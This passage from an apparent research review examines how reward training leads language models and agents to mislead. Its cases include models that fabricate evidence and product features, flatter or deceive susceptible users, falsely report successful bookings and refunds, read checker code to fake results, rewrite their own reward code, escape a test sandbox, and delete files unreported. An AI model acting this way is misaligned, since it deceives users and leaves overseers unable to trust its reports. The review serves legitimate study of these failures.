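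These results show that the same general method can make a model much more accurate when the model and the judge both have the relevant text, but not which change mattered most. In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new prompts but went back to shortened stories and a reward model that saw no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement in accuracy. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so either the newer model or the new prompts had already removed the pattern they call reward hacking. This is hard to reconcile with their summary, which attributes the hacking entirely to the missing text.

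Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the effect Wen and colleagues measured. A model's wrong answers can become more convincing even if its accuracy stays level or improves. The corrected model still got 28% of the questions wrong. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges, so they could not tell whether people would find those wrong answers more persuasive than the ones the model gave before training.

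Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the task-specific reading condition with corrections, and they examined the programming task only briefly. Roughly a third of the programming problems were too long for the model's input, and the model could write no more than 384 tokens. They suggest that the output limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not train a programming model without these limits, so the programming result is in doubt but not overturned. It also depends less on missing information, since most problem descriptions fit in the input.

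The original researchers replied that they had limited the judges on purpose. They gave the reward model no access to the long document so that it would imitate people who don't have time to check every answer against it. They also said that they had never prompted or directly rewarded the language model to deceive people, and that many companies also shorten texts during training because they lack the computing power for long ones.

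The reply is reasonable about the judges, since people often rate answers about documents they have not read, but it is less convincing about the answering model. Cutting the story removes the model's chance to answer correctly, which is unrelated to the limits of human judges. And a developer with a working system would normally notice a model that answered B to nearly everything. Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper did not mention the missing text. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it leaves the story out of the answering model's inputs too, so a reader could easily have missed the difference.

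### Whether the model could have known

The software agent in Lang and colleagues' example has full information about whether the installation failed, but the reading model usually could not determine the right answer. It also had to choose one of the two answers and defend it, so it could not earn reward by saying that the text was insufficient. The reward could therefore improve the model's arguments but not its accuracy.

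The reading model rarely had a settled belief that its false claims contradicted, so most of them were closer to bullshit than to lies. The reward may still have shaped these claims, because it favoured invented evidence that sounded right over invented evidence that did not.

To detect the problem, Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, on the models they had trained. The method had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' models. One possible reason is that those models did not internally distinguish their wrong answers from their right ones, which would have left the probe nothing to detect.

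Neither version of the reading experiment tested the situation the theorem describes, in which the model can find the truth and the judge cannot. Both usually lacked the necessary text in the original version, and both had it in the corrected one. A direct test would give the full story to the answering model but not the reward model, then measure how often the answering model argued for an answer it would reject when asked neutrally.

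Experiments with AI judges give some idea of what happens between these extremes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also used QuALITY. Its "consultants", models that argue for one answer with no opponent, won the judge's vote 36% of the time before they were trained to persuade it and 50% afterwards. The low starting figure may partly reflect the judge's unfamiliarity with their style. After training, the consultants won more often even though they used less evidence, and most of the quotations in their second speech repeated those in the first. Models trained to debate an opponent came to use more evidence.

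*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that judges who heard only one side mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers. Judges who heard no arguments tried to work out the answer themselves and sometimes rejected a right one. If one-sided verdicts were used as rewards, an advocate would often score as well with a plausible falsehood as with the truth.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained alone against a deliberately weakened AI judge learned to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced" into its answers. The judge's verdicts became less reliable during training. They stayed more reliable when a second model criticised each answer, and more so when the first model could respond to the criticism. With that response added, the weakened judge supported nearly the same accuracy as a stronger judge that was given only the answer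 and the criticism. The format of the evaluation can therefore partly make up for a judge's limited ability.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and that this has happened in systems trained on user feedback. But they question how far standard RLHF on annotator feedback turns those incentives into misleading behaviour. A company can give its annotators the full document, more time and a way to verify quotations, but it cannot count on users to check a chatbot's work before rating it.

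## Experiments that reward satisfaction, sales or persuasion

A simulated shop comes closer than the reading experiment to testing Lang and colleagues' theorem. In the Marketplace task, which Liang and colleagues used alongside their Bullshit Index, a customer chooses between three products and sees only their prices. The assistant also has a list of eight features for each product, some of which may be missing. A customer who wants a television with an OLED screen therefore has to rely on the assistant.

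### A shop assistant that knows the product

Liang and colleagues compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. They built 3,600 test cases around the cheapest of the three products. In a third of the cases it had the feature the customer wanted, in a third it did not, and in a third the assistant's list did not show whether it did. They chose this product because customers are happiest to hear that it has what they want, so an honest answer about it can disappoint them most.

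The table shows how often the assistant said that the product had the feature.

| Assistant's list | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The training achieved its aim. More than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase.

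The trained assistant still relied on its list to some extent, since it claimed a feature less often when the list showed that the feature was missing than when the list didn't mention it. Liang and colleagues measured the association between the list and the assistant's claims with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). In Llama-3-8b, this measure fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after training. Training multiplied the odds of an unfounded "yes" by about 21 when the list didn't mention the feature and by about 16 when the list showed that it was missing.

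Some of the change came through hints rather than false statements. Before training, one assistant told a customer looking for an OLED television that the list did not give the panel type for two of the sets. After training, it said that those two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours, which a shopper would probably take as a sign that they were OLED.

The researchers had another language model label four kinds of misleading language, then estimated how each kind affected the value of what customers chose. With the other kinds held constant, paltering (misleading people with true statements) lowered that value by 0.49 on the study's scale before training and by 0.89 afterwards. The harm from unverified claims hardly changed (0.58 before and 0.53 after). Training made paltering the most harmful of the four kinds, and a fact-checker who looked at one sentence at a time would miss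 it. The labels are somewhat uncertain because, although they matched the majority view of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, the raters often disagreed with one another.

Misleading language also increased on other tasks, but by less. In the shop, paltering rose by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. On a test with 100 other assistant roles, such as financial adviser, the four kinds of misleading language rose by about 8% to 10%.

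### Whether the assistant lost track of the truth

Liang and colleagues conclude that the trained model became "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. When the list shows that a feature is absent, the model has just read that fact. Before training, Llama-3-8b correctly reported the absence 61.9% of the time. Training might still have changed how the model read the list, so the researchers also measured its beliefs with multiple-choice questions.

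After training, the model asserted claims far more often even when its measured belief in them was low, and its Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. If training had made the model believe the false claims it asserted, its measured belief in them should have been high.

This supports their conclusion but doesn't settle it. The index tends to rise when a model says yes to nearly everything, because its claims then vary too little to correlate with its beliefs. Reward training may also have distorted the measured beliefs. A more direct test would check the measured beliefs against the product list at both points.

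The conclusion also fits some cases better than others. An assistant that says a feature is present after reading that it is absent has contradicted the information it was given. If the list doesn't mention the feature, the assistant has nothing to contradict, and its confident "yes" is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up

The booking assistant was one of four that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated user feedback. Each started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost every case. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the assistant towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the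 process with the new version.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful desire, such as gambling | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking | Replies that did not mention an error | To report false success or discourage the booking |
| Advice on a risky action | Conversations in which they went ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
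| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

The booking assistant received the error message, so it had the information it needed to report the failure. Instead, it sometimes reported success or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It could also ask for more details as if it had not yet tried to book. These last two responses hide the failure as well as a false report does, even when they contain no false statements.

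The design made honesty harder than usual. The booking tool always failed, and the template for its error message included an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error. That ruled out an honest way to soften the news, such as offering to try again.

### Misleading only the users who reward it

Most people would not give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encouraged them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore changed the therapy-style setting so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

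A small number of susceptible users would make little difference to a model that could not distinguish them from other users. Suppose harmful encouragement gains some reward from a susceptible user and loses some with anyone else. If 2% of users were susceptible, encouraging everyone would increase total reward only if the gain were more than 49 times the loss. A model that can distinguish the two groups can get the gain without the loss. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and responded appropriately to the rest.

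The researchers tested whether the model treated gullible people differently because of something it had learned from human writing. They replaced each user's description with a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the others, in equal numbers. The model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. Nothing in ordinary text suggests that people who like red should be encouraged to gamble, so the difference in treatment must have come from the feedback.

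In another version, the two groups began with identical messages, so the model could identify susceptible users only from how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others, which shows that it could distinguish the groups but made frequent mistakes.

A company could easily overlook a tendency like this. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often barely changed. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training.

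### Reasons for the rewarded behaviour

Williams and colleagues also asked a model from the therapy-style setting to reason in a private scratchpad before replying. They gave it pairs of users who differed only in the traits that marked one of them as susceptible.

The model's reasoning almost never led it to avoid the harmful reply. It usually justified the reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written, and quite often proposed manipulating or deceiving the user for the user's own good. Openly harmful aims were rare. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning), after the human habit of arguing for conclusions one already favours.

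The training rewarded the model's replies and included no scratchpad reasoning, so it never rewarded these justifications directly. When the researchers asked the model for reasoning, it produced reasoning that fitted the replies. Anyone monitoring the scratchpad for hostile plans would mostly have found expressions of concern for the user.

The scratchpads are weak evidence of what caused the replies. Other research has found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its answer. Williams and colleagues analyzed the scratchpads qualitatively and declined to draw firm conclusions about intent.

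### Competing for customers and votes

Sellers and political campaigns care more about whether people act on a message than whether they like it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, two models with about 8 billion parameters each, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between two messages, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. A second method also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each message.

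The table gives results for the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o, used as a checker, found misrepresentation in the sales pitches or disinformation in the other messages.

| Task and model | Win rate against untrained version | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
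| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou emphasise relative changes, such as a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which amounts to about three more misleading posts in every hundred. The changes in sales pitches were far smaller. Llama's increase amounts to about three pitches across the 1,024 products in the test set. The researchers averaged three runs of the checker, which reduces noise in the checking but does not show whether a second training run would give the same result.

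Success and misleading content also did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading without becoming noticeably more successful, while Llama's social media posts won more often but contained less disinformation. When El and Zou showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, the participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. Since very few of the pitches contained any misrepresentation, most of that advantage must have come from something else.

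Some of the examples look more like plain errors. In one post, the trained model gave the number of deaths in a bombing as 80, when the article said at least 78. That change seems unlikely to attract more readers. A better example is a pitch for a watch case that described its "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone. A shopper might well choose the case for that reason.

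### Rewarding a change of mind

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, in which language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, mostly with another language model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

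To make models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the speaking model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the reward model picked one. This method, called best-of-N selection, did not change the speaking model.

For two open Llama models, the selection increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 points, from 7.3, and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, instead raised accuracy by 4.89 points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

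Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they included many checkable claims in their replies, and that the models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. They estimate that, in the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and selection, a model made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30.0% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

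The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The reward favoured giving large amounts of information, and the falsehoods were a by-product.

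In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a closer connection between falsehood and reward. They used records of trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence and three turns to speak. A larger Qwen model played a juror and stated its probability of voting to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

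When a juror started with a 10% probability of guilt, the prosecutor with 4 billion parameters raised that probability by 49 points before training and by 86 points afterwards. The prosecutors made up about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six after 100 training steps. After training, nearly every trial with this sceptical juror included invented evidence, compared with 73% of trials with a juror who started at 50%.

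Wei and colleagues compared 42 persuasive strategies across 8,800 trial transcripts to see which ones the reward favoured, adjusting for the case, the model and the kind of prompt. Inventing evidence, misrepresenting it and pressing the juror to change their mind were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher final probability. Logical argument was also associated with success. The reward did not depend on whether the model convinced the juror honestly, so training could strengthen whichever strategies the model found first.

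The difference between the two studies may come from their settings. A political persuader can draw on any number of true facts, while a prosecutor with a fixed list can add evidence only by inventing it. The listeners also differed. The juror was a language model, and the same model identified the strategies, so the trials do not show that invented evidence would have convinced people.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the prosecutors could recognise their own inventions. One case was the 1804 trial of Francis Smith, who killed Thomas Millwood during a scare about a ghost in Hammersmith. They gave the model the evidence and asked whether it was true that no one had reported a phantom on the night of the killing. They used statements like this to compare versions of the model from different points in training. Inventions from later in training were more blatant, since each version spotted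 them more easily. But later versions were worse than earlier ones at spotting the same inventions, and all versions did worse when asked in the middle of the trial.

Some of the inventions therefore contradicted what the model would say when asked neutrally, but others did not, which is harder to reconcile with Liang and colleagues' picture of a model that still represents the truth internally but no longer reports it. The reward appears to have also damaged the model's ability to understand the evidence. The result resembles the "strategic delusion" described in *Truthful AI*, except that nothing in this training rewarded honesty. The model may have become worse at checking claims because training did not reward checking them.

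### Telling a model to persuade

A model can also mislead because someone instructs it to, with no change to its training. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, had Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The standard version of GPT-4o raised people's belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when instructed to argue for the theory, and lowered it by 12.9 points when instructed to argue against it. Its claims averaged 77 out of 100 for accuracy when it promoted the theories and 89 when it opposed them.

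The researchers then added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The accuracy of claims promoting conspiracies rose to 90, and the increase in belief fell to 4.8 points. In about 15% of these conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against it. In the rest, it could still mislead by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

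An extra instruction removed most of the inaccuracy, so GPT-4o could evidently avoid false claims when instructed to. A tendency learned in training does not depend on an instruction in the same way. Wei and colleagues gave their models the same kinds of task before and after training, so the prompt cannot explain the increase in invented evidence. Although they trained the models only on trials, the models also made up more claims when trying to sell a house or give nutrition advice. El and Zou's models became more misleading in most tests despite instructions in their prompts to stay truthful.

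Prompts can have a larger effect than rewards. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade with facts and evidence reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Selection by the reward model caused a much smaller drop. When Liang and colleagues told several models to serve both the user and a company with its own interests, GPT-4o-mini's unverified claims rose by 26.1%. Neither result shows that reward had favoured such falsehoods, since the models may simply have been following instructions.

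The prompted conversations suggest that training on user ratings would reward a model for arguing the less accurate side. In a version of the experiment with GPT-4o's safeguards removed, participants rated the arguments for conspiracies at 4.11 out of 5 and the arguments against them at 3.84. They also found the model less adversarial when it promoted a conspiracy, and their trust in AI rose more after those conversations. Part of the gap may come from the experiment's design, because participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, and the model had to challenge their views only when it argued against a theory.

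### What carries over to products

Most of these experiments used small models well behind the best available by late 2026. Most also used simulated listeners, and several used a single reward with nothing to offset it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their design were unrealistic, especially the advice setting, where users who took up a risky habit then had a good experience. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. A company that also rewards accuracy should see less of the behaviour.

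Chatbot memory makes the problem worse. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But a chatbot that remembers past conversations may know a lot about its user. The finding about the 2% also means that training can reinforce a harmful pattern even if typical users don't reward it, as long as the model can recognise the few who do.

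Companies also have a commercial reason to optimise for users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model partly on predicted "Love" reactions and tested them on users of its Meta AI chatbot. Among new users, a first-day Love rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week.

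Meta trained a large model on this signal combined with rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. Adding the Love signal with a weight of 0.1 increased users' Love reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the model trained without the signal, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. With too much weight on the signal, the model could also learn to hack the reward by repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", since people often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation.

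Meta decided against this kind of training in another project, which built engaging chat models for a live product. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), the paper on that project, calls predictions of user reactions unsuitable for direct optimisation. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and to skip it when the model asked a clarifying question. A model trained on those clicks would learn to flatter, and to give a long answer when it should have asked what the user meant. The developers kept the predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses, so users' reactions still influence the model, but less.

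The most visible change in Meta's model was a more positive and bubbly tone. Such a tone isn't false in itself, but it could indirectly lead to false statements. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warmer, their error rates rose. To test for this effect, a company would have to train versions of a model that give different weight to users' reactions and compare their accuracy on questions where the pleasing answer is false.

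Much stronger models also show signs of misleading behaviour in commercial tasks. Wei and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, running a simulated vending business, used misaligned strategies to get better prices from suppliers. The test examined a finished model, so it cannot show whether reward training produced the behaviour or the model worked out for itself that bluffing would save money.

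## False claims of success by reward-trained agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to edit files, run programs or change a customer's order. When it stops, it usually reports what it has done. The booking assistant was a very simple agent, but others do work that the user cannot easily follow, so the user may read only the final report.

### Why a false success can earn reward

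In one task from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), an agent had to prepare a dataset, train a prediction model on it and measure the model's performance. An automatic checker confirmed only that the report contained three figures and that a file for the trained model existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up three plausible figures, submitted them with an empty model file and passed. In its written reasoning, the agent described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Thaman detected the made-up figures by recomputing the results on hidden data.

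Simple arithmetic shows why training could favour this. Suppose a passing result scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Let p be the chance that honest work passes, and c the chance that the check catches a fake. Honest work earns p on average, a fake earns 1 − c, and an admission of failure earns nothing. Faking therefore earns more whenever

1 − c > p

If honest work passes 30% of the time and the check catches half of all fakes, faking earns 0.5 points on average and honest work earns 0.3. Honest work earns more if the check catches 80% of fakes, because faking then earns only 0.2. It also earns more if the check still catches only half of fakes but the task is easy enough that honest work passes more than half the time. Lang and colleagues describe the same problem with an evaluator that sees only part of what happened, and here that evaluator is a program.

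Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. When Thaman closed off the shortcuts, the cheating rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, and the models completed just as many tasks. Thaman tested models that had already been trained, so the results don't show how they learned to cheat.

Gaming a check and misleading the user are separate acts. An agent can make up figures to pass a check and then tell the user that it did so. It can also fail a check without trying to game it and then tell the user that everything went well.

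A test that checks only files or a database can also reward gaming without rewarding a false report, because the score is the same whatever the agent writes in its last message. A false report increases the reward only if a person or an AI judge reads it and believes it.

### Early experiments and reports

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game. The first rewarded political flattery, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The trained model then rewrote the code that calculated its own reward in only 45 of 32,768 trials, although it had never practised doing so. The researchers had built the opportunities to game the tasks into the training.

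In 2025, outside testers reported cheating by models that nobody had trained to show it. Thaman cites reports by METR, which evaluates leading models, that OpenAI's o3 gamed its tests. Palisade Research had models play chess and watched for attempts to win by cheating. According to *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, Palisade saw such attempts in 88% of o3's runs, 36% of those of a version of o1-preview and none of those of two Claude models. In all these cases the cheating was aimed at a score or a game, and no user received a false report.

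Thaman summarises another 2025 study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to game coding tasks during reinforcement learning sometimes also became deceptive, sabotaged work or pretended to share their developers' aims in other tests. Some countermeasures reduced the effect. Models rewarded for cheating in one setting could therefore behave misleadingly in others where no one had rewarded them for it.

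The most serious known case happened in July 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

### How often agents game the check

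*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three data-modelling tasks, each with a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. In one task, the agent predicts a number for each row of a table. Many rows come from the same source, such as a single device, and each source has a quirk that the other columns do not reveal. The public test reuses sources from the training data, so an agent can score well by looking up each source's past values. The hidden test uses new sources, so the lookup is useless there.

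The researchers ran seven agents about 180 times each, and two AI judges examined every submitted solution. The judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of their verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. In half of the runs, the prompt warned against such shortcuts, which lowered the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points.

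Prasad and colleagues define reward hacking broadly. Their judges counted ordinary tuning as reward hacking if the result did well on the public test and badly on the hidden one, even if the agent did not set out to cheat. Without the warning, the instructions asked for the best possible score and did not forbid looking up a source's past values. The judges assessed the submitted code, not the agent's closing summary, and the public score in that summary was real. A user would be misled only if the summary did not make the shortcut clear and the user took the score as a forecast for new data.

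*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents on tasks with no honest solution. The agents were asked to set up software that needed a package they could not legitimately obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server. They could make the software's tests pass only by writing a substitute for the package or changing the tests. Without countermeasures, two models, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, made the tests pass in all 16 of their runs.

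Matter scored whether the tests passed, not what the agent told the user, so the figure of 16 out of 16 is a rate of gaming. But the two existing setup programs that Matter examined mostly marked such runs as successful. A user who relied on that mark would be misled even if the agent had described the substitute in its notes.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a reward-hacking test with results for 20 models. A model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. The estimates are rough; for Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate was 4.1%, Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

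According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. One agent, told to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The omission could mislead the user, but the agent would presumably still have cheated by this definition if it had reported the deletion. The tracker's rates therefore cannot be read as rates of lying.

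### How often agents report success falsely

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) traced the source of each answer in five models' attempts at 97 long professional tasks. If a task required the agent to compute a value, and the correct value appeared neither in the output of a program it had run nor in material it had been given, the paper counted the run as gamed. Most of the gamed runs involved such untraceable values, and fewer involved copying a supplied answer.

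The researchers checked the agents' reports by rerunning each task's grading code on the saved work. They counted a claim as false if the agent had claimed success and the second grading confirmed that the work had failed, or if the saved work contradicted a specific statement the agent had made about it. The table gives the number of tasks out of 97.

| Model | Answer without traceable work | Confirmed false claim |
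|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25 | 27 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 38 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 40 |

Sonnet 4.6 rarely gamed its answers but made more false claims than any other model. A test for gaming alone would have ranked it among the two most trustworthy models. About half of its false claims were mild, such as saying all checks had passed when its own figures were below the required level. Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's false claims hid a concrete defect in work it had described as verified.

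Both columns warrant some caution. Sediqin and colleagues say that a gamed verdict shows that no computation could be traced, not that the agent intended to cheat. A model that worked out the right number internally, or remembered it, might get the same verdict. The method also misses most invented values that an agent passes through a program, because they then appear in the program's output. For the false claims, the researchers show that the reports were wrong but not that the agents knew it.

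Customer service offers a clearer example of a misled user. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated conversations in which agents from eight model families handled requests about flights, shopping and phone service. In a typical false success, an airline agent says that a $686 refund has gone to the customer's card, but the database has no record of it. The agent has not gamed the benchmark, which compares the final database with the correct one and marks the task as failed.

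Agents failed 1,730 tasks and falsely reported success in 616 of them, or 36% of the failures and about 6% of all conversations. Advani identified these claims by phrases such as "successfully" and "all set". An agent that made the wrong change and described it accurately could also match those phrases, but people who checked 200 failures agreed with the automatic labels 91.5% of the time.

Advani also gave the conversations to AI judges and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The judges relied on confident closing language, and gave conversations that contained it completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher, whether or not the agent had actually succeeded. No combination of judge and instructions did much better than chance, even when the judge had the full specification of the task. If a developer used scores from judges like these to reward an agent, a confident "all done" would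 be rewarded more than an honest admission of failure. Advani did not train any agents on the judges' scores, so the experiment shows that such training would create an incentive to make false claims, but not that this incentive caused the false claims in these conversations.

Nobody knows how often agents falsely claim success in everyday use. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the site Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects incidents posted online, and an AI classifier labelled 217 of the 3,607 as reward hacking. The site warns that it has not verified the incidents. The collection also includes only incidents that someone noticed, so it probably misses false claims that users believed.

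### Lost track of the work

False claims of success may also have causes other than incentives. After dozens of steps, an agent may lose track of which ones succeeded and make up a plausible account.

Some of Advani's findings count against forgetting as the explanation, because they involve agents that had done too little to have much to forget. False success made up a larger share of failures on easier tasks, where agents claimed to be finished after very little exploration. In a second benchmark, which covered everyday jobs in email, payment and shopping apps, agents that falsely claimed success tended to have looked things up without changing anything.

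If faulty memory explains the false claims of success, agents should also sometimes apologise for failing at tasks they have completed. Forgetting alone would be hard to blame if false claims of success were much more common than false claims of failure. Advani labelled the closing messages of failed runs only, so those labels can't be used to compare the two.

Agents falsely claimed success in 3% of failures in the phone service tasks, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. In the phone tasks, the simulated customer could also act on the system and see its state. An agent that avoids false claims when it could be caught would show this pattern. A forgetful agent would too, because a customer who replies that the phone still doesn't work reminds the agent that the problem remains. Advani notes that one such setting cannot establish the cause.

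### Misread instructions

An agent told to make the tests pass may honestly think any way of passing them is acceptable. If so, clearer instructions should solve the problem, and sometimes they do. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. A detailed list of forbidden behaviour, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Much of the original cheating may therefore have come from unclear limits. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and in four the warnings increased cheating.

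Matter's results separate several versions of this explanation. Some agents were asked to report whether the tests passed, rather than to make them pass. They still wrote substitutes in all 24 of their runs on impossible tasks, so taking the original wording too literally was not the cause. Giving agents a tool for reporting problems changed nothing on its own, since neither model used it. But neither model cheated in any of its 16 runs when an explicit ban on substitutes was combined with a tool that ended the run as soon as the agent reported a problem.

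The need for both parts suggests that some agents understood the rule but kept looking for a way to finish. In an earlier test, Qwen3.5-Plus fabricated the package in 15 of 24 runs despite a rule in its prompt against doing so. In one of these runs, the agent wrote that the rule forbade a substitute and then created one anyway, calling it "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". As Matter points out, agents write such notes before acting, and the notes may not explain why they acted.

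Reward training can itself cause a misreading. If training has rewarded a model for passing tests thousands of times, the model may learn to interpret any request about tests as a request to pass them. An explicit rule could then correct the behaviour in one conversation without removing the habit. Surrounding cues can also have a strong effect. The prompt in Repo2Run, an existing setup program, stressed passing the tests, and agents still fabricated in 13 of 16 runs even with the ban and the reporting tool added. When Matter replaced that prompt with one that put less weight on passing, the number fell to zero.

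### Imitation of status reports

People seldom write "your refund has been processed" unless they have processed it, and written records contain many more announcements of finished than unfinished work. A model that has learned this pattern could announce success simply because that is how a job normally ends.

In the everyday-app benchmark in Advani's study, the agent ends by recording its status as a success or a failure. Advani had to exclude two of the four agent designs because they recorded a success every time they finished, whatever had happened. Those entries never varied, so they look more like a way of closing the task than an assessment of it. The other two designs recorded a success in 75.8% of the failed runs that had a recorded status.

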